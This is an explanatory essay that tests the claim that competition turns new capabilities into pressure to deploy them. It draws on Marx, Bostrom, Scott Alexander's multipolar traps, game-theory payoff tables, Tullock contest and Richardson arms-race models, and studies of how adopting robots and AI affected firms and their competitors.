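# How competition turns new capabilities into pressure to deploy them

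## The claim and where it comes from

Competing companies, states and other organisations often adopt a new technology sooner, or use it more widely, than any of them would have chosen to alone. A mill owner buys power looms because a rival mill has them, and a country orders a missile because its neighbour has ordered one. Economists and political theorists have described this dynamic since at least the nineteenth century. In recent years, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it to explain why developers release systems that some of them consider dangerous. Hardly anyone disputes that such pressure exists in some cases, but there is much less agreement about how general it is and what conditions it requires.

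Craig Shelton gives a short, sweeping version of the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Threaten Civilization. It Reveals It* (2026). Shelton argues that every actor works to increase its own measure of success, and that actors doing this alongside one another end up competing. Competition then makes every capability "a potential advantage" and every advantage "a pressure toward deployment". On this account, an arms race can arise without an aggressor or a blunder, because it is the normal state of any system with several such actors.

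Shelton calls the starting condition "runaway local optimization". An actor optimises locally when it improves its own measure of success without counting the effects on the larger system around it, as a video platform does when it raises viewing time and ignores the sleep its users lose. This differs from the mathematical sense of "local", which describes a solution better than those near it but not the best overall. Local optimisation is "runaway" when nothing inside the system stops it, though something outside may, such as a law, a bankruptcy or a lake running out of fish.

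Almost any capability is a *potential* advantage to somebody, so the middle step of his argument, as he words it, is close to true by definition. He then drops the word "potential" and says that every advantage creates pressure to use it. But a capability that might help its owner but in fact doesn't creates no such pressure. The middle step is worth testing only if it means that using the capability actually improves an actor's position against its rivals.

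Shelton himself thinks competition has a deeper cause. He holds that over several centuries the West gave up its shared account of reality as having an inherent order and purpose. He calls this loss "ontological evacuation". In his account, people came to treat truth as measurement, value as price and intelligence as computation. He argues that people who share no idea of what is good can only improve what they can still measure, and that this leads to rivalry. He therefore thinks regulation and technical work on AI safety treat symptoms.

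History gives some reason to doubt this thesis. Medieval Europe had the common vocabulary whose loss Shelton regrets, and its princes fought each other for centuries. Two parties can also agree entirely about what is good and still both want control of the same river crossing. In any case, a reader can accept either the thesis or the three steps without the other, because the steps concern what happens once several actors each pursue their own measure of success, and the thesis concerns how they came to do so.

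### Earlier versions

Marx gave a numerical example of the mechanism in *Capital Volume One* (1867). A manufacturer's workforce makes 12 articles a day, which sell for a shilling (12 pence) each. Materials cost sixpence an article and the day's wages are five shillings, which leaves him a surplus of one shilling. He then finds a method that doubles output to 24 articles with the same labour. To sell twice as many, he cuts the price to tenpence, and his daily surplus rises to three shillings. Marx says the extra gain lasts only until the method becomes general, because a "coercive law of competition" forces the other manufacturers to adopt it.

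Extending his calculation a little also shows how strong that force is. A rival who keeps the old method and has to match the price of tenpence takes in ten shillings a day and pays out eleven. Once the other manufacturers have switched and the price has dropped to ninepence, each of them is back to the original surplus of one shilling a day, while the rival who kept the old method loses two.

Marx, like Shelton, thought competition had a deeper source. In his chapter on accumulation, Marx writes that competition makes each capitalist feel the inner laws of capitalist production "as external coercive laws", so that he must keep enlarging his capital merely to preserve it. The two men name quite different sources, a mode of production and a lost metaphysics, but they describe competition itself in much the same way, which is one more reason to examine it separately.

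The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument beyond markets in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He asked what would happen if beings who spend part of their time on play, art, friendship and conscious enjoyment had to compete indefinitely with beings who spend none. If those activities use more resources than they bring in, he argued, the beings who enjoy them will become rarer, and a technologically advanced civilisation might end up with nobody in it whose life is worth living, even if nobody intended that outcome. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably avoid it.

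Ten years later the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected more than a dozen examples of this pattern, from arms races to the competition for university places, in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He argued that when people compete for one thing, those who sacrifice some other value to get more of it prosper and those who refuse drop out. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and no one is better off relative to the others. He called these situations multipolar traps. He thought they could be escaped, and listed four things that hold them back: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that competitors often win by giving people what they want, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three but thought it might well strengthen coordination.

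Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes on civilisational risk, has done much to spread the term. In *Transcript of Episode 7*, a podcast conversation, he and Rutt discuss it as a generalisation of the tragedy of the commons, the arms race and the race to the bottom. An action harms the whole in the long run but helps whoever takes it so much in the short run that, without a law to prevent it, everyone else must do the same or lose. Schmachtenberger argues that technology makes this worse because a human group can invent a tool in a fraction of the time that its prey, or its neighbours, need to adapt. Lions and gazelles are rivals too, but mutations reach both at about the same slow rate, so gazelles get faster as lions do.

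Shelton credits Schmachtenberger with the remark that "in a rivalrous economy, all technology is weaponized". He gives no reference, and a search for the sentence found no original. *War on Sensemaking II* has the nearest wording. Schmachtenberger says there that almost everything is being weaponised, but he is talking about ideas in the culture wars, not technology. The passage closest in meaning is about the plough, and comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a conversation between Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023). A people that reveres the buffalo may refuse to castrate the animal and whip it across a field. Neighbours who accept the plough harvest more, grow more numerous and survive the bad years, and they win when the two groups clash. Schmachtenberger concludes that a technology becomes "obligate" if it confers competitive advantage.

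He offers the plough as a thought experiment and says that events did not happen exactly this way anywhere. His wording is more careful than Shelton's, because he states the claim conditionally and allows that a group may survive by using a comparable technology instead. The example also conflicts with Shelton's history, since ploughs and the wars of people who had them are thousands of years older than the modern West. Other writers have applied the argument to particular fields. They include the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who writes about military and economic competition between states, and theorists who build formal models of AI races.

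### Four concepts from economics and game theory

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others, so the actor leaves it out of its own calculation. In an example from Alexander's essay, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so each farm earns $700 when all the filters are running. If one owner then switches his off, he earns $999 a month and every other farm earns $699.

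| Monthly effect | The farm that switches off | The other 999 farms together | The whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter cost saved | +$300 | $0 | +$300 |
| Loss from the extra waste | −$1 | −$999 | −$1,000 |
| Net | +$299 | −$999 | −$700 |

The owner gains $299 because the other owners bear $999 of the damage. This is a small example of local optimisation. Every other owner can gain the same $299 by switching off their filter, however many filters are still running, and if they all do, each farm earns nothing. Once more than 300 filters are off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they started with.

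Game theorists use the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, to describe where such a process ends. It is a set of choices, one for each actor, from which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two bakers each open a shop in either a large town, where the trade is worth 6, or a small one, where it is worth 4. If they pick the same town, they split its trade. In each cell below, the first number is baker A's earnings and the second is baker B's.

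| | B opens in the large town | B opens in the small town |
|---|---|---|
| A opens in the large town | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| A opens in the small town | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

If both are in the large town, either would gain by leaving, getting 4 instead of 3. Once they are in different towns, neither gains by moving. The game therefore has two equilibria, and in both the rivals choose different towns. This shows that competition does not always push rivals to do the same thing, which matters for any claim that they must all deploy what one of them has deployed.

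In the prisoner's dilemma, the players do end up doing the same thing, and all of them are worse off for it. ServiceSpace's *Multi-polar Traps*, a transcript of another exchange between Schmachtenberger and Hagens, contains a story that fits this pattern. Two tribes share a forest. If one tribe spares the trees, the other will cut them down and use the wealth against it in the next war. The numbers here are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the tribe concerned.

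| | Tribe B spares the forest | Tribe B fells it |
|---|---|---|
| Tribe A spares the forest | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Tribe A fells it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Tribe A does better by felling the trees whatever tribe B does. If B spares the trees, A gets 4 by felling and 3 by sparing. If B fells them, A gets 2 by felling and 1 by sparing. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to fell. That leaves the hillside bare and gives each tribe 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both spared the trees. A promise to spare them does not help, because each tribe has a reason to break it even if it is sure the other will keep it.

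An outside authority can help by imposing a fine. A fine of 2 for felling makes sparing the forest the better choice in every case. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, proposes a similar remedy for pollution, a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises to $200 over 15 years, with a matching tariff on imports from countries that do not tax carbon. Schmachtenberger answers that some countries will keep buying the untaxed goods, and that voters in countries that keep the tax will press for repeal as they fall behind. In the exchange about the forest, he grants that law and enforcement prevent most such traps within a single state. But states, like the tribes, have no authority above them to impose a fine.

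A coordination game looks similar but behaves quite differently. The forest example becomes one if timber taken while a trusting neighbour holds back is worth only as much as timber felled when everyone cuts, which changes the 4 to a 2.

| | Tribe B spares the forest | Tribe B fells it |
|---|---|---|
| Tribe A spares the forest | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Tribe A fells it | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now there are two stable outcomes: both tribes spare the trees, or both fell them. Neither tribe wants to switch alone, but everybody is better off if both spare the trees. A tribe will do so if it thinks its neighbour is more likely than not to do the same. Inspection or a credible announcement may be enough to give it that confidence, though neither would be enough to secure restraint in the prisoner's dilemma.

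People often confuse coordination games with prisoner's dilemmas. In the 2023 conversation, Schmachtenberger describes a prisoner's dilemma in words that suggest a coordination game. He says of charging the full environmental cost of raw materials that "either everybody has to, or nobody can". But by his description, a firm that undercut the others would still win their customers, even after all of them had agreed to charge the full cost, so the agreement would not hold without enforcement. Which game AI developers are in depends on their payoffs, and calling their competition a "race" does not settle it.

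### The claim as three conditionals

Shelton presents his chain of steps as a "structural inevitability", but the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single step. If each step held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in only about half. The steps are easiest to test when stated as follows.

1. If several actors each optimise their own measure of success, they become rivals: one actor's gain of something scarce is another's loss. This fails where they want different things, where there is enough for all of them, or where one actor's success adds to another's.

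2. If actors are rivals, every new capability (anything an actor is able to do, whether or not it does it) gives an advantage to the actor that uses it. This fails for a capability that costs more than it returns or that injures its user. It also fails for one that all the rivals acquire at once, since nobody's relative position then improves.

3. If using a capability gives an advantage, an actor that holds it back expects to lose by doing so, given what its rivals do. That expected loss is the pressure to deploy, whether deployment means a public release, a restricted one or use inside the organisation. The step fails where rivals would hold back too, where a rule binds all of them, or where the capability is worth more as a secret. And even where the pressure is real, an actor may have larger reasons to resist it.

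## How separate optimisers become competitors

Actors who each pursue their own success are not necessarily competitors. A ferry company and the only hotel on the island it serves may both care only about profit, yet each gains when the other does well. If the ferry company adds a second sailing and brings more visitors, the hotel fills more rooms. Now suppose a second hotel opens. If the number of visitors who need a bed is fixed at 1,000 a week, each hotel can gain guests only by taking them from the other, so the two hotels are rivals even though the owners' goals have not changed.

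Real cases usually mix shared and opposing interests. The ferry company and the first hotel both want more visitors, but if a visitor has $300 for the whole trip, a higher fare leaves less for the room. The two hotels compete for guests, but if they advertise the island as well as themselves, they may attract people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The first step of Shelton's argument, from separate optimisers to rivals, therefore holds only for the part of their business where one's gain is the other's loss.

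Rewards for rank create competition even where everything else is plentiful, because only one of an island's two hotels can be the best-rated, however good both become. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) analyses tournaments in which candidates compete for a few prizes by doing something burdensome to prove their quality. When there are more candidates or fewer prizes, the candidates use up a larger share of the benefit in proving themselves, and in a very large field they use up nearly all of it. In the paper's main model, a harder test does not reduce that share, because candidates do less of whatever the test demands but find each unit of it more burdensome.

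### A contest for one prize

Gordon Tullock introduced a standard economic model of rivalry in work on lobbying. Corchón's *The theory of contests* also applies it to lawsuits, elections and wars. Each of n rivals spends something to try to win a prize worth V, and nobody gets their spending back, win or lose. A rival's chance of winning is its share of total spending, as if each dollar bought one lottery ticket.

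Let S be what all the others spend. A rival who spends x then expects to gain

V × x/(x + S) − x.

An extra dollar raises the chance of winning by S/(x + S)², so it is worth spending as long as V × S/(x + S)² is more than 1. The rival stops when that expression equals 1. If all the rivals are alike, they all stop at the same x, which makes S equal to (n − 1)x and total spending equal to nx. The condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, which gives

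x = (n − 1)V/n².

The table below gives the results for a prize of 100. The last column assumes that the rivals draw lots if none of them spends anything.

| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain | Each would expect to gain if nobody spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

As more rivals compete, each spends less, but their total spending rises. They would all be better off if nobody spent anything, since one of them would still win the prize.

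Restraint does not last because each rival can gain by abandoning it. Suppose two rivals agree to spend only 1 each, so that each expects to gain 49. If the first raises its spending to 9, it will win nine times out of ten and its expected gain rises to 81, while the second's falls to 9. The second rival's best response is to spend 21. The first rival's best response to that is about 24.8, and they then settle at the equilibrium of 25 each. Every move made sense for the rival who made it, but each rival's expected gain has fallen from 49 to 25.

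Corchón points out, however, that the best reply in this model first rises and then falls as the other side spends more. If one rival has committed itself to spending 64, the other does best to spend only 16, and against 100 it does best to spend nothing.

Actors can also want the same prize without competing for it. Suppose two firms are each spending $25 on tickets that cost them $1, and a third firm would have to pay $2 per ticket. Its first ticket would add only $2 to its expected winnings, which is what the ticket costs, so it stays out. The number of rivals also depends on what they could earn elsewhere. If each could earn $4 from other work, the contest attracts five of them, because with five rivals each one's expected gain is also $4. If other work pays only $1, the contest attracts ten.

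How much rivals spend also depends on how strongly spending decides who wins. Tullock's general version raises each rival's spending to some power before working out the shares. At a power of zero, the winner is picked at random and there's no reason to spend anything. At a power of one half, two rivals spend 12.5 each instead of 25. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), once the power is 2 or more, rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average.

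*Search Contests* (2026) describes a contest in which the players also spend the full value of the prize. Each player pays for one attempt after another until it has a result good enough to enter. With a prize of 100, five players and a cost of 2 per attempt, each player makes ten attempts on average and spends 20, so together they spend 100 and expect no net gain.

### Selection, imitation and anticipation

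The rivals in these models work out their best move. Most real firms can't do that precisely, but competition can still change how they behave in at least three ways.

Competition can work through selection, even if no firm changes its mind about anything. In the classic paper *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argues that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might wrongly credit them with foresight.

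Alchian also gives a business example in which wages rise and every employer truthfully tells a researcher that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already happened to employ fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than other firms, so more of them survive, and the industry ends up with fewer workers per machine.

This changes the first step of Shelton's argument, because selection can happen even if nobody is optimising anything. According to Alchian, a firm doesn't have to be especially good at anything. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

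Selection works only if firms differ from one another and keep their habits, and if losses put firms out of business. It is often slow. If one firm in a hundred uses a better method, and the firms that use it grow 5% a year faster than the rest, they will take about 94 years to make up half the industry, or about 11 years if they grow 50% a year faster. A firm with rich backers may also go on making losses for a long time.

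Survival is also weak evidence that a firm was doing the right thing. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by luck.

Imitation is usually faster, because a firm can copy a successful rival without anybody going bankrupt. Alchian thought uncertainty gives managers good reason to copy. They cannot tell in advance what will pay, but they can see what seems to have paid for others, and a manager who fails while following normal practice is easier to forgive than one who fails with his own idea. He explained customary mark-ups and advertising policies this way. Sometimes a firm copies badly and stumbles on something better,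 which others then copy.

Imitation works only if others can see the success and can see and reproduce its cause. If one of the island's hotels starts serving free breakfasts in the same month that the ferry company adds a sailing, the other hotel may copy the breakfasts even though the extra sailing brought the guests. The speed of imitation depends on what is being copied. A rival can match a price in a day but may need several years to build a similar factory. Firms can also learn from their own trials, but Alchian doubted that this leads them to the best available method. He compared such a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never find the top of the mound.

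Firms can react even faster by anticipating what a rival will do. The two rivals in the contest model each spend 25 from the start if each expects the other to. A firm may even act earlier than it would have without rivals, to avoid coming second. To anticipate its rivals, a firm must know who they are, roughly what the prize is worth to them and what they can do. It also helps if rivals can see each other's moves. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that when contestants move one after another, a few of them are enough to use up almost the whole prize, although with only two, moving in turn makes no difference.

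Firms that act on expectations can be wrong. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) examines players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the result. Overconfidence always draws more players into the contest, and it can push their total spending above the value of the prize. But when overconfidence is high relative to the number of players, a further increase makes each player spend less, perhaps because they think they need less effort to win.

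### Waste is not the same as runaway

Ten rivals who together spend $90 competing for a $100 prize waste most of its value, but each stops at $9 because a tenth dollar would bring back less than a dollar. In the contest model, the value of the prize always limits spending, since a rival who expects to lose money can spend nothing instead.

Rivals' total spending stays within this limit on average, but it can exceed the prize in a single contest. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, study contests in which the highest spender is certain to win and rivals vary their spending at random to avoid being predictable. Total spending exceeds the prize in about half of the contests with two players, and in 44% when the number of players is very large.

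Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that people in laboratory experiments regularly spend more than the theory predicts in lottery contests like Tullock's. Researchers' explanations include mistakes, slow learning and the pleasure of winning. The overspending normally shrinks when people play the same simple contest repeatedly, but it did not shrink in some experiments with longer contests, such as a tug-of-war. These results are a reason to treat the equilibrium figures as low estimates, but they are far from showing that spending never stops.

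The limit is much weaker if spending makes the prize bigger. Suppose two rivals compete for $100, and every dollar either spends adds 50 cents to the prize. In equilibrium each spends $50, which raises the prize to $150. If every dollar adds 90 cents, each spends $250 and the prize is $550. In both cases each rival expects to gain $25, the same as when the prize was fixed at $100. If every dollar adds a dollar or more, there is no equilibrium, because each rival always gains by spending more. Corchón has to rule this case out by assumption. This case could describe the early years of a market that grows as fast as firms invest in it, though hardly a market in which most potential customers have already bought.

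### When escalation has no limit

The best-known model of runaway competition came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He supposed that a country builds up its arms faster when its rival has more of them, and more slowly when its own are already a burden. A constant grievance pushes it to arm whatever the rival does. If two countries are exactly alike, their levels of arms stay equal, and the speed at which each level x changes is

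x' = (a − m)x + g,

where a is the strength of the reaction to the rival, m is the drag of cost and g is the grievance.

Suppose m and g are both 1. If a is 0.5, the level stops changing when 0.5x = 1, so arms settle at 2. If a is 0.9, they settle at 10. If a is 1 or more, they never settle. The table shows what happens to two countries that start with no arms.

| Years from the start | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
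|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 268 |

Grievance aside, each side wants its level to be a/m times the other's. When a/m is 1.2, each side wants 20% more than its rival. They cannot both have that, so they keep building. Governments have set targets of this kind. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, mentions Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

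The outcome is different if each side reacts only to the gap between them. Two equal rivals then have no gap to react to, and the level settles at g/m however strong the reaction is. Richardson considered this version but rejected it as a description of nations because arms races do occur. It may describe some firms better, such as a shop that wants to match but not beat the prices across the street.

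Among firms, x could be a yearly budget for research or new equipment. The reaction a would be how much a firm raises its budget over the next year for each dollar in its rival's budget. It should be high where customers quickly move to whoever is ahead and the firm in second place earns little. The drag m would include the cost of borrowing, a shortage of skilled staff and diminishing returns on extra projects. Investors who are willing to cover losses lower m, so they can turn a stable rivalry into a runaway one even if neither firm reacts more strongly to the other. The constant g would stand for a firm's own reasons to invest, such as customers it cannot yet serve.

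One restrained actor may be enough to prevent a runaway race. With two unequal rivals, the race settles if the product of their reactions is smaller than the product of their drags. Suppose one has a reaction of 1.2 and the other 0.5, while m and g remain 1 for both. The product of the reactions is 0.6, which is less than 1, so the two settle at 5.5 and 3.75. If both had a reaction of 1.2, the product would be 1.44 and they would never settle.

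More competitors make the balance harder to keep. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when each pair is stable. For example, two rivals with a reaction of 0.6 settle at 2.5 each. If a third joins and each reacts to the combined arms of the other two, the total reaction is 1.2 and they no longer settle. In the contest model, by contrast, each rival spends less as more join.

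Slow reactions can also destabilise an arms race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study two countries that respond to out-of-date levels of their own and their rival's arms. With a reaction of 0.5 and a drag of 1, the race settles by their formula if the delay is under about 1.05 years. With a longer delay, the countries take turns overshooting and the swings grow. An earlier analysis had put the limit three times higher, which Faria and Martynyuk attribute to an error.

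Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The rivals in them react to what they see without asking whether the race is worth its cost, whereas those in the contest model consider whether each dollar is worth spending. Real actors are somewhere in between, and they also run out of money. Richardson suggested that unstable growth could lead to war, and Smith adds that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy.

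The evidence for Richardson's equations is fairly weak. He cited as support the exponential growth in military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. But Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third country. He reports that most surveys of later studies find little evidence of a stable relation of this kind between rivals' military spending. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time they both went nuclear. Similarly, two firms that double their budgets every year may be reacting to each other or to the same growing demand.

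## When a capability becomes an advantage

In Tullock's contest, every extra dollar a rival spends improves its chance of winning, but some of the money real firms spend on machines, software and training does nothing for their position. The second step of Shelton's argument, that competition turns every capability into an advantage, doesn't account for this. A new capability puts a firm ahead of its rivals only if it works in practice, the people who choose between the rivals value the result, the rivals lack it for a time, and the firm has the skills and equipment to use it.

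Some capabilities don't work well enough outside the laboratory. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that programmers in controlled experiments finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, whereas the largest field study of experienced open-source developers found that AI made them 19% slower. A software company that bought those tools to overtake its rivals would have become slower instead, at least on that kind of work.

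A capability can also work perfectly without attracting customers. If one of the island's hotels learns to change its bed linen in half the time, no guest will choose it for that reason unless the hotel uses the saving to lower its prices or improve its rooms. Customers' beliefs about a capability matter too. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), which reports interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh, describes a case in which a freelancer's skill at a task lost value because a client believed AI could do the task, whether or not AI did it well.

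A lead disappears when rivals acquire the same capability. Companies now rewrite their web pages so that AI search tools will cite them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on this practice, warns that one company's gain may fall to zero once the practice is widespread. Suppose ten travel sites each get 10% of the citations, and a rewritten page attracts twice as many as an ordinary one. The first site to rewrite its page gets 18%. Once five sites have done so, each of the five gets 13%, and once all ten have, each is back to 10%.

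Finally, a capability may become an advantage only when other conditions are in place. He and colleagues cite research showing that the big investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only alongside reorganised work, new skills and less centralised decision-making. Sometimes the business just needs to be large enough. If a robot costs $100,000 a year and saves $1 on each unit, a factory that makes 300,000 units a year gains $200,000 by using it, while one that makes 50,000 units loses $50,000.

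### New value and business taken from rivals

A firm can gain from a new capability by creating new value, for example by using less fuel to do the same work, or by taking customers from its rivals, which economists call business stealing. Only business stealing hurts rivals that don't adopt the capability, so a capability can pay for itself without harming the firms that lack it.

The two are hard to tell apart by looking at the adopter's accounts. Suppose each of the island's two hotels has 500 guests a week and makes $100 on each guest. The table shows three things hotel A might do. For simplicity, suppose also that A's new equipment and its place on the booking site cost nothing, and that guests like the two hotels equally.

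| What hotel A does | Weekly change for A | Weekly change for B | Weekly change for guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its costs by $10 a guest and keeps its price | +$5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Gets the top place on a booking site and draws 50 guests from B | +$5,000 | −$5,000 | $0 |
| Cuts both its costs and its price by $10 a guest and draws 50 guests from B | +$5,000 | −$5,000 | about +$5,000 |

Hotel A gains $5,000 every time. To find out whether it has taken business, someone has to look at hotel B.

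The price cut also shows that business stealing can have benefits. Hotel B loses as much as it does from the booking site, but the island uses fewer resources to serve the same number of visitors, and the visitors pay less. Other ways of taking business destroy value. If hotel A posts invented complaints about hotel B, it may win the same 50 guests, but it also misleads everyone who reads the complaints. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) finds a pattern consistent with firms using generative AI to target their rivals more easily.

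### Industrial robots in France and Spain

Two studies of industrial robots measured what happened to the firms that adopted them and to competitors that did not. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015 and traced robot purchases through a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. Only 598 firms, about 1%, bought robots, but they employed a fifth of the manufacturing workforce.

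The researchers compared each robot buyer with other firms in the same industry and local labour market, allowing for differences in initial size and value added per worker. Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays for materials and services. It grew about 20% more at the firms that bought robots, and hours worked grew about 11% more. Giving larger firms more weight reduces these differences to about 9% and 5%.

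To measure the effect on competitors, the researchers calculated what share of each firm's market belonged to firms that had bought robots. Suppose firms with robots make 30% of all cutlery sales and 10% of garden tool sales. A firm that sells only cutlery then has a score of 30%, and a firm that sells three-quarters cutlery and one-quarter garden tools has a score of 25%. The researchers could then compare firms in the same main industry that faced different amounts of competition from firms with robots.

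With larger firms again weighted more heavily, a score 10 points higher was associated with a 2.5% fall in employment at the competing firm (95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 4.6%). Value added fell by 2.1%, but its interval runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 1%, so the evidence that competitors lost jobs is stronger than the evidence that they lost value added.

Acemoglu and colleagues then added the two effects together. At the sample's average level of adoption, industry employment was 3.2% lower than it would have been without robots, because growth at the adopters added 0.7% and losses at competitors subtracted 3.9%. This total excludes any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries. Among exporters, whose prices the researchers could observe, robot adoption was associated with lower prices, similar to the example of the hotel that cuts both its costs and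 its price.

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, which included questions about robots every four years. Firms with output one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to adopt robots later, and exporters were 3 to 5 points more likely to do so than similar firms that sold only in Spain.

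To allow for this, Koch and colleagues compared each firm with its own past and reweighted the sample so that adopters and non-adopters were alike in sales, growth, productivity and several other respects. They estimate that robots raised output by almost 25% within four years, though the interval could be as long as seven years because the survey covered robots so rarely. Employment at the adopters rose by about 10%.

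When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs and a somewhat larger share of their output. The French estimate, scaled to a change of the same size, is a similar job loss of about 12%.

The Spanish measure has a weakness because when robot users win customers for any reason, their share of sales rises and other firms' sales fall, so the two are bound to move together. Koch and colleagues report that the result holds when they count robot-using firms instead of sales. When they used the number of robots installed in each industry, adopters still did better than non-adopters as robots spread, but non-adopters' estimated losses were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

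Neither study assigned robots to firms at random, so part of what looks like an effect of robots may be the prior strength of the firms that bought them. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that firms with better prospects may be more likely to buy robots. Competitors' losses don't rule this out, because a manufacturer with a popular new product might buy robots to keep up with orders, and its rivals would have lost those customers anyway.

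The Spanish study goes further towards an answer because Koch and colleagues check whether future adopters were already pulling ahead before they had robots. In the reweighted sample, firms that would report robots four years later already had about 7% more output than expected. They treat this as no difference because it isn't statistically significant. But the figure is almost the same as the one they get with no controls, which suggests that the reweighting made the estimate less precise without removing the head start. When they allow for the head start, their estimate of the effect of robots drops from almost 25% to about 19%, which is still large.

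Robots probably helped their owners and hurt at least some competitors, though by how much is uncertain. Research on automation also has mixed findings. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups* notes that some studies find a negative relationship between automation and employment.

### What AI adopters have gained so far

Researchers have measured what AI adopters do far better than the advantage they gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The study covered three generations of tools: software that completes a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

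Developers who used all three generations made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes to a program. They worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use. Lines of code rose the most, to about 17 times the usual number.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through several stages, and people at each later stage must do something with what arrives from the stage before. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code cannot make up for a shortage of human effort at all. To see what 0.25 means, take a single stage and give code C and human effort H equal weight. The stage's output is then

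Y = [½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3).

If C and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code while people work as before raises Y to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because people can review and launch only so much of it.

Finding customers was a further obstacle. The researchers also examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. Either way, because total use did not rise, a developer whose new app did well was probably taking users from somebody else's.

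Other digital markets show the same flood of new products. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. They also cite a study of a stock-image marketplace where AI-made images crowded out existing sellers. This is business stealing, though the existing sellers were competing with many newcomers as well as with established rivals that had adopted AI.

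He and his colleagues studied a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each completed. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues check before accepting it.) The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The developers who adopted AI early had already been far more productive than the others, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record.

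The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. The gains were largest in newer code and barely present in the oldest. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated checks soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers reversed or repaired changes no more often than before, so there was no sign of a fall in quality on those measures.

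The firm gave its staff AI tools without spending limits, and He and colleagues suggest treating its results as an upper bound for the industry. Their data show that the firm produced more code, but not whether it won any customers from competitors.

Surveys of managers also cover profit, but their evidence is much weaker. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Eighty per cent of those who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44%. About 6% said AI had a "significant" effect and accounted for at least 5% of profit. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it has an interest in the results. The answers are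 also opinions more than measurements, since few respondents can know what their firm's profit would have been without AI.

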